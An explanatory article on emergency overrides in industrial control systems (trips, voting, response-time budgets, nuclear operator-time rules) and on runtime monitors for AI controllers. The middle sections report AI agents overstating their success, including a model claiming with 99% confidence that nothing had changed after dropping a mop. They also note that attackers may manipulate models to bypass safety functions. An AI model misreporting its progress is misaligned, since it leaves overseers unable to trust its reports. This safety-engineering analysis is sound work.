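# Emergency override modes in automated control systems, and the risks of relying on them for AI execution

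## What an emergency override is and what it is made of

An emergency override removes a controller's authority over a system, or gives another command priority over the controller's, because leaving the controller in charge has become dangerous. Examples include a pressure switch cutting off a boiler's burner and a driver braking while cruise control is holding the car at speed. The overridden controller may be a thermostat, an autopilot, a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Whatever takes over is the fallback, and the aim is a safe state, which is a condition that can last as long as necessary with the hazard absent or under control.

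### The control loop and the protection system

An operator uses an electric heater to keep a tank of liquid at 60 °C, the set point. A sensor measures 58 °C, the controller compares this with the set point and turns the heater up, the liquid warms, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, comparing and acting a control loop. The heater is the actuator, the part through which commands change the physical world.

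Ordinary faults can make the loop dangerous. If the sensor slips out of the liquid and measures the cool air above it, the controller will keep adding heat until the liquid boils, even though the controller hasn't broken. If the heater's relay welds shut, no controller, however sophisticated, can switch the heater off.

Plants with serious hazards therefore have a protection system, which is separate from the normal controller and acts only when it detects a hazardous condition. The tank might have a second sensor, a simple relay and a second power switch, which together cut power to the heater at 85 °C whatever the controller commands. That cut-off is called a trip, or a scram in a nuclear reactor. Process engineers call the whole assembly a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with fixed limits, and final elements such as valves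 and switches.

The Honeywell safety consultant Prasad Goteti, in *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (2020), puts figures on such an arrangement for a pressure vessel. The controller holds the vessel at 3 bar. An alarm calls the operator at 3.5 bar, a trip closes a shutoff valve at 3.75 bar, a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar, and the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure is 5 bar. Goteti assumes that the control loop fails and sends the pressure up once in ten years. Each such occasion is a demand on the protection. The trip fails on one demand in 100, the relief valve also fails on one in 100, and a ruptured vessel always finds a source of ignition. The expected frequency of an explosion is then

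0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.00001 per year,

or one in 100,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the three failures are independent, which is the main reason for keeping protection apart from control. In Goteti's design the trip has its own pressure transmitter and valve. If the trip and controller shared a transmitter, and that transmitter was the part that failed, the trip would miss every resulting demand. Its probability of failure would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the estimate would worsen a hundredfold, to one explosion in 1,000 years. The alarm at 3.5 bar has a similar problem. It is part of the controller, so the fault that raises the pressure may also silence it, and Goteti gives it no credit in the calculation.

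Regulators have turned this reasoning into rules. Under the general design criteria of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a reactor's protection system must start automatically. If it loses power or is disconnected, it must fail into a safe state or another state that the designer can show to be acceptable. Criterion 24, on separation, requires that if any single control component fails, or any component shared by control and protection, the remaining protection system must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. The two systems may therefore share some components, provided that the protection system can survive losing them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects independence "wherever reasonably practicable", even for low-integrity safety functions.

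Keeping the safety system separate from the control system costs money, and there is a case for merging them. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* lists easier simulation, common spare parts and less training among the gains. It also lists the risks. An engineer reprogramming the controls may change a safety function by accident, and there can be common-cause failures, such as a firmware bug that affects two supposedly separate logic solvers in the same way. Even systems in separate cabinets with separate power supplies can pass faults to each other as data over digital links. The NRC staff's draft guide, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), therefore calls for independence of communication as well as physical and electrical independence. To keep out unauthorized access, the staff would accept a hardware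 device that passes data in only one direction.

### Three meanings of "override"

Engineers use the word for actions with very different effects on safety.

Automation can override a person. An operator may set the tank's heater to full power by hand, and the trip will still cut the supply at 85 °C. An interlock acts earlier, by blocking the dangerous command itself. It might, for example, stop anyone from switching on the heater while the tank is empty. HSE describes interlocks as blocking hazardous commands from both operators and automatic control systems. Such protective equipment works without information about who or what issued the command, which is part of its appeal when the commands come from an AI.

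A person can also override automation by pressing an emergency stop, or by switching the tank's controller to manual and setting the heater directly. The NRC requires nuclear plants to have equipment outside the control room so that staff can promptly shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe condition even if they can't reach the control room.

In the remaining sense, someone overrides the protection itself. For example, a technician who wants to test the 85 °C sensor without stopping production may disable the trip for an hour. Bypass is the clearer name for this, but plant documents often call it an override too. HSE uses the word in this sense when it asks operators to have procedures for "override management", covering authorisation, security, recording, monitoring, review and reset. An active override shown on a control panel may therefore mean either that the protection has acted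 or that it has been disabled.

### Shutdown, backup controller or human

Shutdown is the simplest fallback. The trip cuts the power, the tank cools, and nobody has to do anything more to keep it safe. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions like this, such as isolating the plant or removing power, from active ones, such as injecting an inhibitor into a chemical reaction or supplying emergency cooling. Active protection must keep working after the trip, so it depends heavily on electricity, water or compressed air. A nuclear reactor needs both kinds. The scram stops the chain reaction, but the fission products keep giving off heat, so the NRC requires a system that can remove that heat on either onsite or offsite power, despite any single failure. Even ordinary machines can be stopped in several ways, which machine builders categorize by when, if ever, the power goes off.

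An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the cold tank, because something must keep flying it. The fallback is therefore a backup controller, usually simpler than the one it replaces and easier to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal for autonomous vehicles and drones on this pattern, which engineers call a Simplex architecture. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report on a finished vehicle. In a Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller trained on data runs the system while a monitor checks it. When the monitor detects unsafe behaviour or a broken constraint, a switch hands control to a verified safe controller. The switch must happen while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe.

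A human is the most flexible fallback and, by engineers' planning figures, the least reliable. HSE treats an operator who has to act as part of the safety system, and assumes that the operator of a well-designed system fails on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the assumed rate may fall to one in 100, the same as for the ordinary trip on Goteti's vessel. For people under stress, which is likely in an emergency, Goteti lists a failure probability between 0.5 and 1. These figures are design conventions, not measurements of any particular crew.

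### Detect, decide, switch, act, hold

Every override has to complete the same five steps, whichever fallback it leads to.

An override must *detect* the hazard, or a condition that comes before it. The choice of measurement matters. For a stirred chemical reactor, HSE recommends measuring the torque on the stirrer rather than the speed of its shaft, because the shaft can keep turning after it has lost its blades. Something must then *decide* whether the reading calls for an override. On Goteti's vessel, this means comparing the pressure with 3.75 bar. Where the fallback is human, a person may have to judge an unfamiliar situation.

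Next, authority must switch from the old controller to the fallback, so that only the fallback's commands take effect. A trip is a crude but effective way to do this when it breaks the circuit downstream of the controller, because no command from the controller can then restore the power. HSE prefers a trip signal that acts directly on the final contactor (the heavy switch that feeds a motor) to one that passes through a programmable motor control centre, which can fail in ways that are hard to predict.

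The fallback must then act on the physical system. According to HSE, actuators are often the least reliable part of the tripping process. Valves stick, and a valve that regulates flow well may not shut it off completely. A common safeguard is to fit the valve with a spring that closes it as soon as the signal or power is lost.

Last, the override must *hold* the safe state. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the designer can justify it. For the pressure vessel, Goteti's specification has the shutoff valve reopen once the pressure is below 3.75 bar, but leaves the method of reset for the designer to define. If the control valve is still stuck and the shutoff valve reopens by itself, the pressure will climb back to the trip point, and each cycle will again rely on equipment that fails once in 100 demands.

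An override fails when its five steps together take longer than the process safety time, which is the interval between a failure and the resulting hazardous event if no protection acts. It also fails when it is unclear whether the old controller or the fallback has authority, and the two either issue conflicting commands or issue none.

### AI execution

AI execution means an AI system issues commands that take effect in a plant, a vehicle or a computer network. A model that predicts when a pump will need repair is executing if its output stops the pump, but not if it leaves the decision to an engineer. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by issuing commands to software or machines, is executing when it changes a firewall rule or deletes a database.

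Much of the AI now used in industry still falls on the advisory side of that line. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places predictive models mostly in the layers close to the machinery, where they flag anomalies and recommend actions, and large language models mostly in business networks. But some industrial controllers already blur the line by running small pre-trained models for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state, which puts machine learning inside the fallback itself. Advisory AI can also affect overrides. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which a human fallback requires.

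The process industry offers an encouraging precedent for letting an AI act when a working override is in place, because its safety case doesn't rest on the ordinary controller. HSE will not accept a claim that such a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years. It treats the controller's failure as the start of an accident and doesn't count the controller as a defence against one. But HSE calls the direct control of a process by a learning system novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. It therefore doesn't go as far as letting a neural network replace a thermostat with no other changes, even where separate protection keeps the process safe.

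That caution is well founded. How much protection an override gives depends partly on how often the controller gets into trouble. If an AI drove Goteti's vessel to its trip point once a year instead of once in ten years, the same trip and relief valve would allow ten times as many explosions. The trip also works because somebody knew beforehand that pressure was the danger and that 3.75 bar was the place to stop. It is much less clear what to measure for an agent with access to a company's network. Finally, a thermostat cannot disable its own trip. For AI, CISA and its partners list among the known risks that attackers can manipulate data, models and software to bypass functional safety measures, in which case the controller and its override are no longer independent.

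## What triggers an override

A trigger detects a hazard and determines whether to start an override. It can fail by missing a real hazard or by acting when there is none, and most trigger design is meant to reduce one of these failures without increasing the other.

### From thresholds to predictions

The most familiar trigger is a threshold on a measured quantity, such as the 3.75 bar trip point on Goteti's pressure vessel. That value is a compromise, because at 3.1 bar ordinary fluctuations around the 3 bar set point would keep stopping the plant, and at 3.95 bar there would be almost no room before the relief valve opens at 4 bar.

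The logic solver relies on a transmitter, which turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and its reading may be wrong. A transmitter that reads too high will trip a healthy plant, which Goteti calls a safe failure. Reading too low is a dangerous failure, because the system doesn't respond when the pressure rises. Some transmitters can diagnose their own faults. In Goteti's specification, a fault signal starts a repair timer, and the valve closes if technicians haven't fixed the transmitter before the timer runs out.

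An override can also trigger when two sensors measuring the same thing disagree. The logic solver acts if the gap between their readings stays above a tolerance for longer than a set time. The delay is needed because healthy sensors may respond at slightly different speeds. If two thermometers in a tank read 60 °C and 75 °C, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so the response has to be safe in either case. A system that relies on one sensor can't make this comparison. The original Boeing 737 MAX had this weakness, because its flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

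A watchdog timer triggers an override when a controller stops sending its regular pulse, or heartbeat. Each pulse restarts a countdown in a separate circuit, which shuts down the plant if the countdown reaches zero. A controller that pulses every 100 milliseconds might have a countdown of 300 milliseconds, so that one lost pulse doesn't stop production. Watchdogs detect crashed programs and cut cables before temperatures or pressures become abnormal. They don't detect a controller that is running normally but issuing bad commands. They can also fail to detect a frozen control calculation if a background routine sends the heartbeat, because that routine may keep running. Programmers avoid this by sending the pulse only when a control cycle has finished.

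A worker who smells smoke or sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine can press a button to stop the machine, even if its designer never anticipated either hazard. The equipment mostly just carries the signal, so the override depends on somebody being there, noticing the problem and reaching the button in time. The planning figure of one failure in ten for a human response applies here too.

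A predictive trigger acts before the system has crossed any limit. The simplest kind extrapolates from the current trend. For example, a vessel at 3.4 bar whose pressure is rising by 0.1 bar per second will reach 4 bar in six seconds. A walking robot needs a more elaborate trigger, because a lean that is harmless at a standstill may make it fall at speed. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a neural network on simulated falls and recoveries of a Unitree G1 humanoid. From the robot's posture, joint positions and velocities, the network estimates how close a separate balancing controller could bring the robot to standing still and upright within three seconds. The balancing controller takes over if the predicted recovery is poor, or if the prediction is too uncertain because the training data contained nothing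 similar.

Errors in a system's estimate of the current state carry over into its predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal model has lost the obstacle's location, it predicts a clear path, and a trigger based on that prediction does not activate the override.

### Voting among redundant channels

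Designers can reduce both kinds of failure by installing several channels, each with its own sensor, that vote on whether to trip the plant. In one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the plant, while two-out-of-two voting requires both to agree and two-out-of-three requires any two of the three.

Suppose that each channel misses a real hazard with probability 0.01. Suppose also that in any month without a hazard each has a probability of 0.01 of developing a fault that makes it call for a trip, and that technicians repair such faults only at the end of the month. All these failures are independent. One-out-of-two voting then misses a hazard only if both channels do:

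0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

It trips falsely unless both channels stay quiet:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199.

Two-out-of-two reverses the two figures, because both channels must now fail to cause a false trip and either can block a real one. Two-out-of-three misses a hazard if exactly two channels miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

The same sum gives its chance of a false trip.

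| Voting | Chance of missing a real hazard | Chance of a spurious trip in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Two-out-of-three is so common because it comes second in both columns, as it does in Goteti's rankings for safety and for freedom from spurious trips. Compared with one-out-of-two, it misses three times as many hazards but cuts spurious trips by a factor of 67. The operator also knows which sensor to suspect when one reading differs from the other two, and a technician can take one channel out for testing while the other two keep monitoring. However, it requires a third channel, and the arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently, which would not hold in a common-cause failure such as a blockage in one pipe feeding all three transmitters.

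Voting among sensors reduces only the sensors' share of the risk. In one of Goteti's calculations, with yearly testing, the transmitter contributes 0.005 to the trip's probability of failure on demand, the logic solver 0.0005 and an ordinary shutoff valve 0.05. Even three perfect transmitters would leave the total above 0.05. Applying one-out-of-two voting to the valves, by adding a second valve so that either one can stop the flow, reduces their share to 0.0025 and the total from 0.0555 to 0.008.

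### What spurious trips cost

A spurious trip at a chemical plant stops production and forces operators through an unnecessary shutdown and restart. In a moving vehicle, a false activation can itself be dangerous. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a car braking suddenly on a clear highway, and warns that such activations also erode trust.

The loss of trust can be rational. Goteti's vessel faces a real demand once in ten years. If faulty equipment also trips it falsely once a year, operators will see about ten false trips for every real one, and anyone who assumes that the latest trip is false will usually be right. The danger is that they may then restart without investigating, or bypass the trip to keep production going, in which case it won't respond to any real demand.

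How many false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm saves and what it wastes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked this out for AI models controlling a simulated robot arm, where each alarm stops the arm, resets the scene and starts again. In simplified notation, the break-even false-alarm rate is

f = (p × d × S) / ((1 − p) × C).

Here p is the share of attempts that would fail, d is the share of those failures that set off the alarm, S is the average saving from stopping a failure early, and C is the loss from interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. For one model, p was 0.137, and d was 0.879 for a monitor that watched for lack of movement. Measured in resets, S was only 0.09, because a failed attempt would otherwise just run until its time limit, while C was 1.24. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 1%, but the monitor's actual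 rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. Even an ideal detector that caught every failure at the start would break even with false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts.

Those limits are so strict because failures in the simulation wasted time but did no damage. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it. S would rise to 1.09 and C to about 1.40, since the replacement attempt might do damage too. The break-even rate would then be about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using. The tolerable false-alarm rate for an AI controller depends on how much harm a failure would do, so a rate that suits one application may not suit another.

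### Watching the plant, the input or the AI's confidence

All the triggers so far can guard either an AI controller or a thermostat, and one based on the plant's measured state works whatever the cause of the trouble. In simulated walking with random pushes, the monitor that Feng and colleagues built for the humanoid predicted every eventual fall and raised no false alarms when the robot wasn't pushed. Under the hardest pushes, its high-confidence warnings came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. The balancing controller took over in 20.2% of runs with those pushes, but only 12.2% ended in a fall without the monitor, so roughly two takeovers in five were unnecessary. Even with the monitor, 8.9% of runs ended in a fall.

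State triggers miss whatever the sensors don't measure. This is a serious gap when the AI's job is perception, because there may be no separate instrument to show that it has misread a scene. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the normal approach. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and amount of detail with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal activity with patterns from its correct detections. The percentages below are the paper's results converted into shares of the images the network got wrong and right.

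| Monitor | Network's errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar image | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal activity | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Discarding a fifth of the images at random would also have caught a fifth of the errors and lost a fifth of the good results. The position and image monitors did barely better than random discarding. Only the monitor of internal activity flagged errors at a clearly higher rate than good results, and it still missed four out of five errors.

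The image monitor's weakness is that it detects unfamiliar inputs, which the network may still get right. When the researchers added moderate fog, the monitor rejected 76% of the images that the network got wrong and 79% of those it got right, so it was detecting the fog rather than the errors. This can still be useful if conditions are bad enough. Under the heaviest electronic noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the image monitor rejected every one. The monitor of internal activity caught only 6% of the errors, since a monitor that relies on the network's internal activity can degrade along with the network.

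One way to keep harmless novelty from setting off a monitor is to train it on the failures that matter. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for cameras that look for people, where the worst error is a confident report that nobody is there when someone is. The monitor learns to predict when the camera system will miss a person.

Learned monitors still need a threshold, but physical limits don't determine it as they do for a pressure vessel, so engineers usually set it using successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest anomaly score from 19 such runs. If conditions stay the same, a new successful run is as likely as any of those 19 to have the highest score of the 20, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

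Conditions often change after an alarm threshold is set. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms with a monitor that reads a robot-control model's internal activity, but measured 26.5% on new tasks. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) addresses this by updating the threshold after each successful run. In simulation, this produced 8–9% false alarms, compared with 8–23% for a fixed threshold, though the rate rose to 19–37% when several conditions drifted together. Updating after failed runs as well reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29% of failing runs, down from 94%, because the threshold had adapted to failure.

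The easiest trigger to implement is to ask the AI how confident it is and intervene when the answer is low. But models tend to be confident even when they are wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found agents that predicted they would succeed on 77% of tasks but succeeded on 22%. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), mean confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded.

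*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on simulated household chores, and sometimes made an action fail or an object drop. One model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. When the simulator made it drop the mop, it reported that nothing had changed, again with 99% confidence. No confidence threshold below 99% would have caught the error.

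Reported confidence carries some information. A standard test measures how often a randomly chosen correct judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 50% being chance. Across the models and types of judgment, the results ranged from 53% to 93%. A designer could therefore use confidence to decide which actions a person should check first, if tests on the particular model support it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that the number shouldn't be read as a probability of success without recalibration. Yang and colleagues recalibrated all eight models by fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, which brought the two closer together. But recalibration can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one if the model reported 99% confidence in both.

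Confidence also isn't independent, because it comes from the same model that made the decision. Like the alarm built into the controller on Goteti's vessel, it may be useful, but a safety case shouldn't count it as a separate layer of protection.

### Hazards that nobody specified

To set up a threshold, somebody names a hazard, finds a measurable sign of it, chooses a limit and installs a sensor. *Functional safety* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, formalizes this process by requiring a hazard and risk assessment to define what each safety function must do. If the assessment overlooks a hazard, the later steps never happen, and redundant sensors for other hazards don't help. For example, three perfect pressure transmitters will not trip a vessel if a toxic by-product forms while the pressure is a normal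 3 bar.

Yang and Wang encountered this with a monitor for a simulated car's pedestrian detector. Their rule required the detector to report any object it classified as a pedestrian, within 30 metres ahead, with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden people, the detector failed the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. The monitor performed much better than the runway monitors, for a hazard that its designers had defined precisely.

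In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover these cases. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. That works in a simulator, which holds a record of what each object is. On a road, the monitor would need a second, independent way of recognizing people.

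More rules will catch more of the errors that engineers can foresee. To catch the rest, a trigger has to respond to unfamiliar conditions. Zheng and colleagues want AI components to report "unknown" when the assumptions behind their outputs no longer hold, which would at least give an override a signal to act on. Feng's humanoid monitor goes further and treats any sufficiently unfamiliar state as one from which the robot can't recover. This causes more false alarms, and it only helps when the danger looks unfamiliar.

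Some dangerous actions look normal. In one household test by Yang and colleagues, a model told to eat some bread picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. No action had failed and no physical quantity was out of range. The mistake was harmless with an eggplant but might not be with a bottle of medicine. A threshold could prevent it only if somebody had specified in advance which object the robot must not pick up.

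## How much time an override has

In *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?* (2017), the safety engineers Roche and Summers warn that a trigger can detect the right hazard and still be useless if the fallback finishes acting too late.

### Process safety time and the time left after the trip point

Process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event it causes. It is a property of the process, so a faster valve doesn't change it. Much of that time may pass before the protection system can detect anything. Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that maintains the IEC's process-industry standard, gives an example on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis. When the pump that sends coolant to a chemical reactor fails, the coolant keeps moving for a while, and the reactor slowly warms through its normal range before reaching the trip temperature. The metal sleeve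 around the thermometer also has to warm up, so minutes may pass before the protection system can respond.

*Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) splits process safety time into the time to reach the trip point and the time left afterwards, and treats the time left as more useful for design. Marszal said in January 2025 that his committee planned to base its response-time requirement on the time left, calling it "maximum equipment response time", because engineers were using "process safety time" in conflicting ways.

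The confusion can be dangerous. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 7 bar, trips at 10 bar and has a limit of 16 bar, and a failure makes the pressure rise by 0.5 bar per second. The process safety time is 18 seconds, but the first 6 seconds pass before the trip point. The time left is

(16 − 10) / 0.5 = 12 seconds.

An engineer who assumed a trip could take up to 18 seconds might accept one that takes 15. The pressure would then reach 17.5 bar before the trip finished.

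*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) uses the same formula for a first estimate, then checks it with a simulation of the plant, because real pressures and temperatures rarely rise at a constant rate. If the vessel's pressure began rising twice as fast once it passed 13 bar, the 12 seconds would shrink to 9. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, advises that the safety system should respond quickly enough even under worst-case conditions.

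### The response-time budget

Each step of the override uses up some of the time left after the trip point. The requirement is

detection + decision + switching + actuation + process lag < time available.

Process lag is how long the process keeps moving towards the hazard after the actuator has finished operating. A reactor, for example, may keep heating after its feed valve has shut.

The vessel's sensor takes 0.5 seconds to register the pressure, the logic solver takes 0.3 seconds, and the valve takes 4 seconds to close, including the time to cut its power. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the pressure rises at the full rate until the valve has closed and then immediately stops rising.

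| Event | Time after trip point | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure reaches the trip point | 0 s | 10 bar |
| Sensor registers it | 0.5 s | 10.25 bar |
| Logic solver commands the trip | 0.8 s | 10.4 bar |
| Valve finishes closing | 4.8 s | 12.4 bar |
| Vessel reaches its limit if nothing acts | 12 s | 16 bar |

An operator who needs 60 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and close the valve would finish 48 seconds after the vessel reached its limit, a delay too long for training to eliminate.

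The time budget also has to account for measurement error. A transmitter that reads 0.5 bar low won't trip the plant until the true pressure is 10.5 bar, which delays the trip by another second.

The choice of equipment can add much more delay. A list of typical response times in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) gives 0.5 to 1 second for a pressure transmitter mounted directly on the equipment, and as much as 10 to 25 seconds for one that senses the pressure through a fluid-filled capillary tube. The slower transmitter could use up the vessel's whole time allowance before the logic solver received a high reading. Shutdown valves take 0.5 to 2 seconds per inch of valve size, depending partly on whether air or hydraulic fluid drives them.

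Marszal's consultancy starts from a standard allowance of 10 seconds: 1 for the sensor, 1 for the logic solver and 8 for the valve. Engineers then look for exceptions, such as a 30-inch valve that can't practically close in less than 30 seconds. Marszal wants a separate limit for each component, because a valve supplier who knows only the total can't tell how fast the valve has to be.

Having time to spare before an override must act is also useful. Gould describes a refinery that uses water sprays to cool steam before it enters older pipes designed for no more than 280 °C. If the spray water fails, a trip shuts off the steam, which can set off shutdowns across the site. Simulation showed that a trip with two set points and a time delay could give the ordinary controller a chance to correct milder failures without endangering the pipes.

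### Why engineers leave half the time unused

Many engineers require a trip to finish within half of the time available. For the vessel, that limit is 6 seconds, so the 4.8-second trip passes.

The rule has no clear origin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls it a commonly cited but somewhat arbitrary rule of thumb. Marszal suggests that some engineers adapted it from the Nyquist sampling theorem, which requires sampling at more than twice the frequency of the fastest oscillation being measured. That theorem does not obviously apply to a valve that closes once. Marszal rejects the rule, and the clause he reads out from the IEC standard requires only that the response bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time, with no factor of two.

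Dearden offers a better reason for leaving a margin, which is that equipment slows down with age. Deposits make valves stick and delay sensors, and worn or swollen seals can slow a valve even in a clean fluid. If a component's response time grows by a fraction *g* each year, compounding, then a response time of *T* when new becomes

*T* × e^(*gn*)

after *n* years. A trip that uses half the available time when new can double its response time before it is too slow. Over ten years that corresponds to growth of about 7% a year.

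For equipment with no known problem, Dearden suggests assuming 0.5% a year for logic solvers and 2% for sensors and valves in clean service. Where fouling is likely and no test data exist, Dearden suggests starting with 7%. These rates give the following response times for the vessel's trip.

| Age of equipment | Clean service | Fouling service |
|---|---|---|
| New | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| 10 years | 5.8 s | 9.4 s |
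| 20 years | 7.0 s | 18.6 s |

In fouling service, the trip would exceed the 12 seconds during its fourteenth year, but in clean service it would still have 5 seconds to spare after twenty years. The half rule treats both cases the same, so it can be wasteful for one plant and inadequate for another.

Dearden's percentages are estimates to use until measurements are available, and some equipment hardly slows at all. The automation standards body ISA (2002) reports that historical tests at nuclear plants showed minimal changes in the response times of protection channels from one test to the next. It makes sense to time the trip when it is new and again at each periodic test. For equipment that may foul, Dearden suggests testing after 3, 6 and 12 months before settling on a longer interval.

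### When the fallback is a person

Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, applies the half rule to people and adds a minimum response time. The operator's response should take no more than half of the process safety time. The time allowed for it should also exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, or 10 minutes if the work involves going out into the plant. Within that time, the operator must diagnose the problem, correct it and reach safety. Together, the two conditions rule out a human response to any hazard that develops in less than about 10 minutes, or 20 minutes for work in the plant.

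EEMUA's stricter alarm guidance recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm that a safety case relies on, according to Akintoye and Harrow. They simulated three failures in a unit that purifies xylene: a blocked outlet that raised the pressure, a loss of refrigerant that overheated a compressor's discharge, and a loss of feed that drained the bottom of a column. All three left far less than 20 minutes to respond, so the designers could not count the alarms as safety layers.

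Bridges still argues for using people where time allows, because an operator can recognize a false alarm and avoid a spurious shutdown. The plant has to show that its operators respond quickly enough, which may mean drilling each operator on each alarm once a year. The aim is a failure rate below one in ten.

### How US nuclear regulators decide whether to count on an operator

Reactors trip automatically, but a plant's safety analysis may rely on people for some of the steps that follow. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) gives the agency's reviewers guidance on judging whether that reliance is justified, though an applicant may defend a different method.

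The applicant calculates the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. A separate analysis estimates the time required by breaking the job into steps such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump. The estimate includes time for diagnosis, communication and walking. The analysis has to assume the smallest crew the plant's licence allows and only the instruments that would survive the accident.

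The applicant then adds a margin for uncertainty. One margin that the NRC accepts is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. Suppose 40 minutes are available, the job takes 15, and the worst mistake takes 8 to correct, for a total of 23 minutes. The job fits in the time available. But the difference between the time available and the time the job takes is only 25 minutes. Because that is less than 30, NRC staff would examine the case more closely and expect the applicant to have people who didn't make the original estimate check it by at least two methods.

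Finally, the plant's operating crews carry out the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces their control room. At an existing plant, every crew takes part. Their average time must not exceed the estimated 15 minutes, and each crew's own time plus the 8-minute margin must be less than 40. If one crew took 33 minutes, the action would fail the test, however fast the others were. If the applicant can't find a manual method that passes, the NRC advises considering automation.

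The American Nuclear Society (ANS) has a standard for these decisions, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set time tests for deciding whether an operator could perform an action or a machine had to. The 1994 edition specified the minimum time a design had to provide before its safety analysis could count on an operator. ANS meant these intervals as design allowances, not predictions of how fast a crew would work. The NRC accepts the standard's way of dividing up a task, but warns that its times come from tests on analog controls and may not be accurate elsewhere. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how a plant should identify, calculate, validate and track its own time limits.

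An operator action must meet other conditions besides having enough time. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) quotes one from ANSI/ANS-58.8, which is that one mistake in one manipulation must not take the plant outside its design requirements. The notice also repeats the agency's position that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

The NRC issued the notice because plants were replacing automatic actions with manual ones, or shortening the time allowed for manual ones, without enough analysis. At Salem Unit 2, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new water source before a storage tank ran dry. A 1996 procedure change left them 11.3 minutes to do this after a small pipe break. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could manage this in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close automatically. The plant's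 simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so crews had never practised the extra steps under time limits. The analysis had also left out the time a credible mistake would add.

### Where the 30-minute rule comes from

Under the NRC's guidance, reviewers look more closely when the time margin is less than 30 minutes. European regulators instead use 30 minutes as the period after an accident begins during which the plant should be safe without any operator action.

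*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes the 30-minute rule as accepted international practice for power reactors and states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is meant to make designers provide automatic systems large enough to cope unaided, for example with enough cooling water that nobody has to start another pump in the first half hour. Its premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when many alarms are sounding and nobody yet understands the situation.

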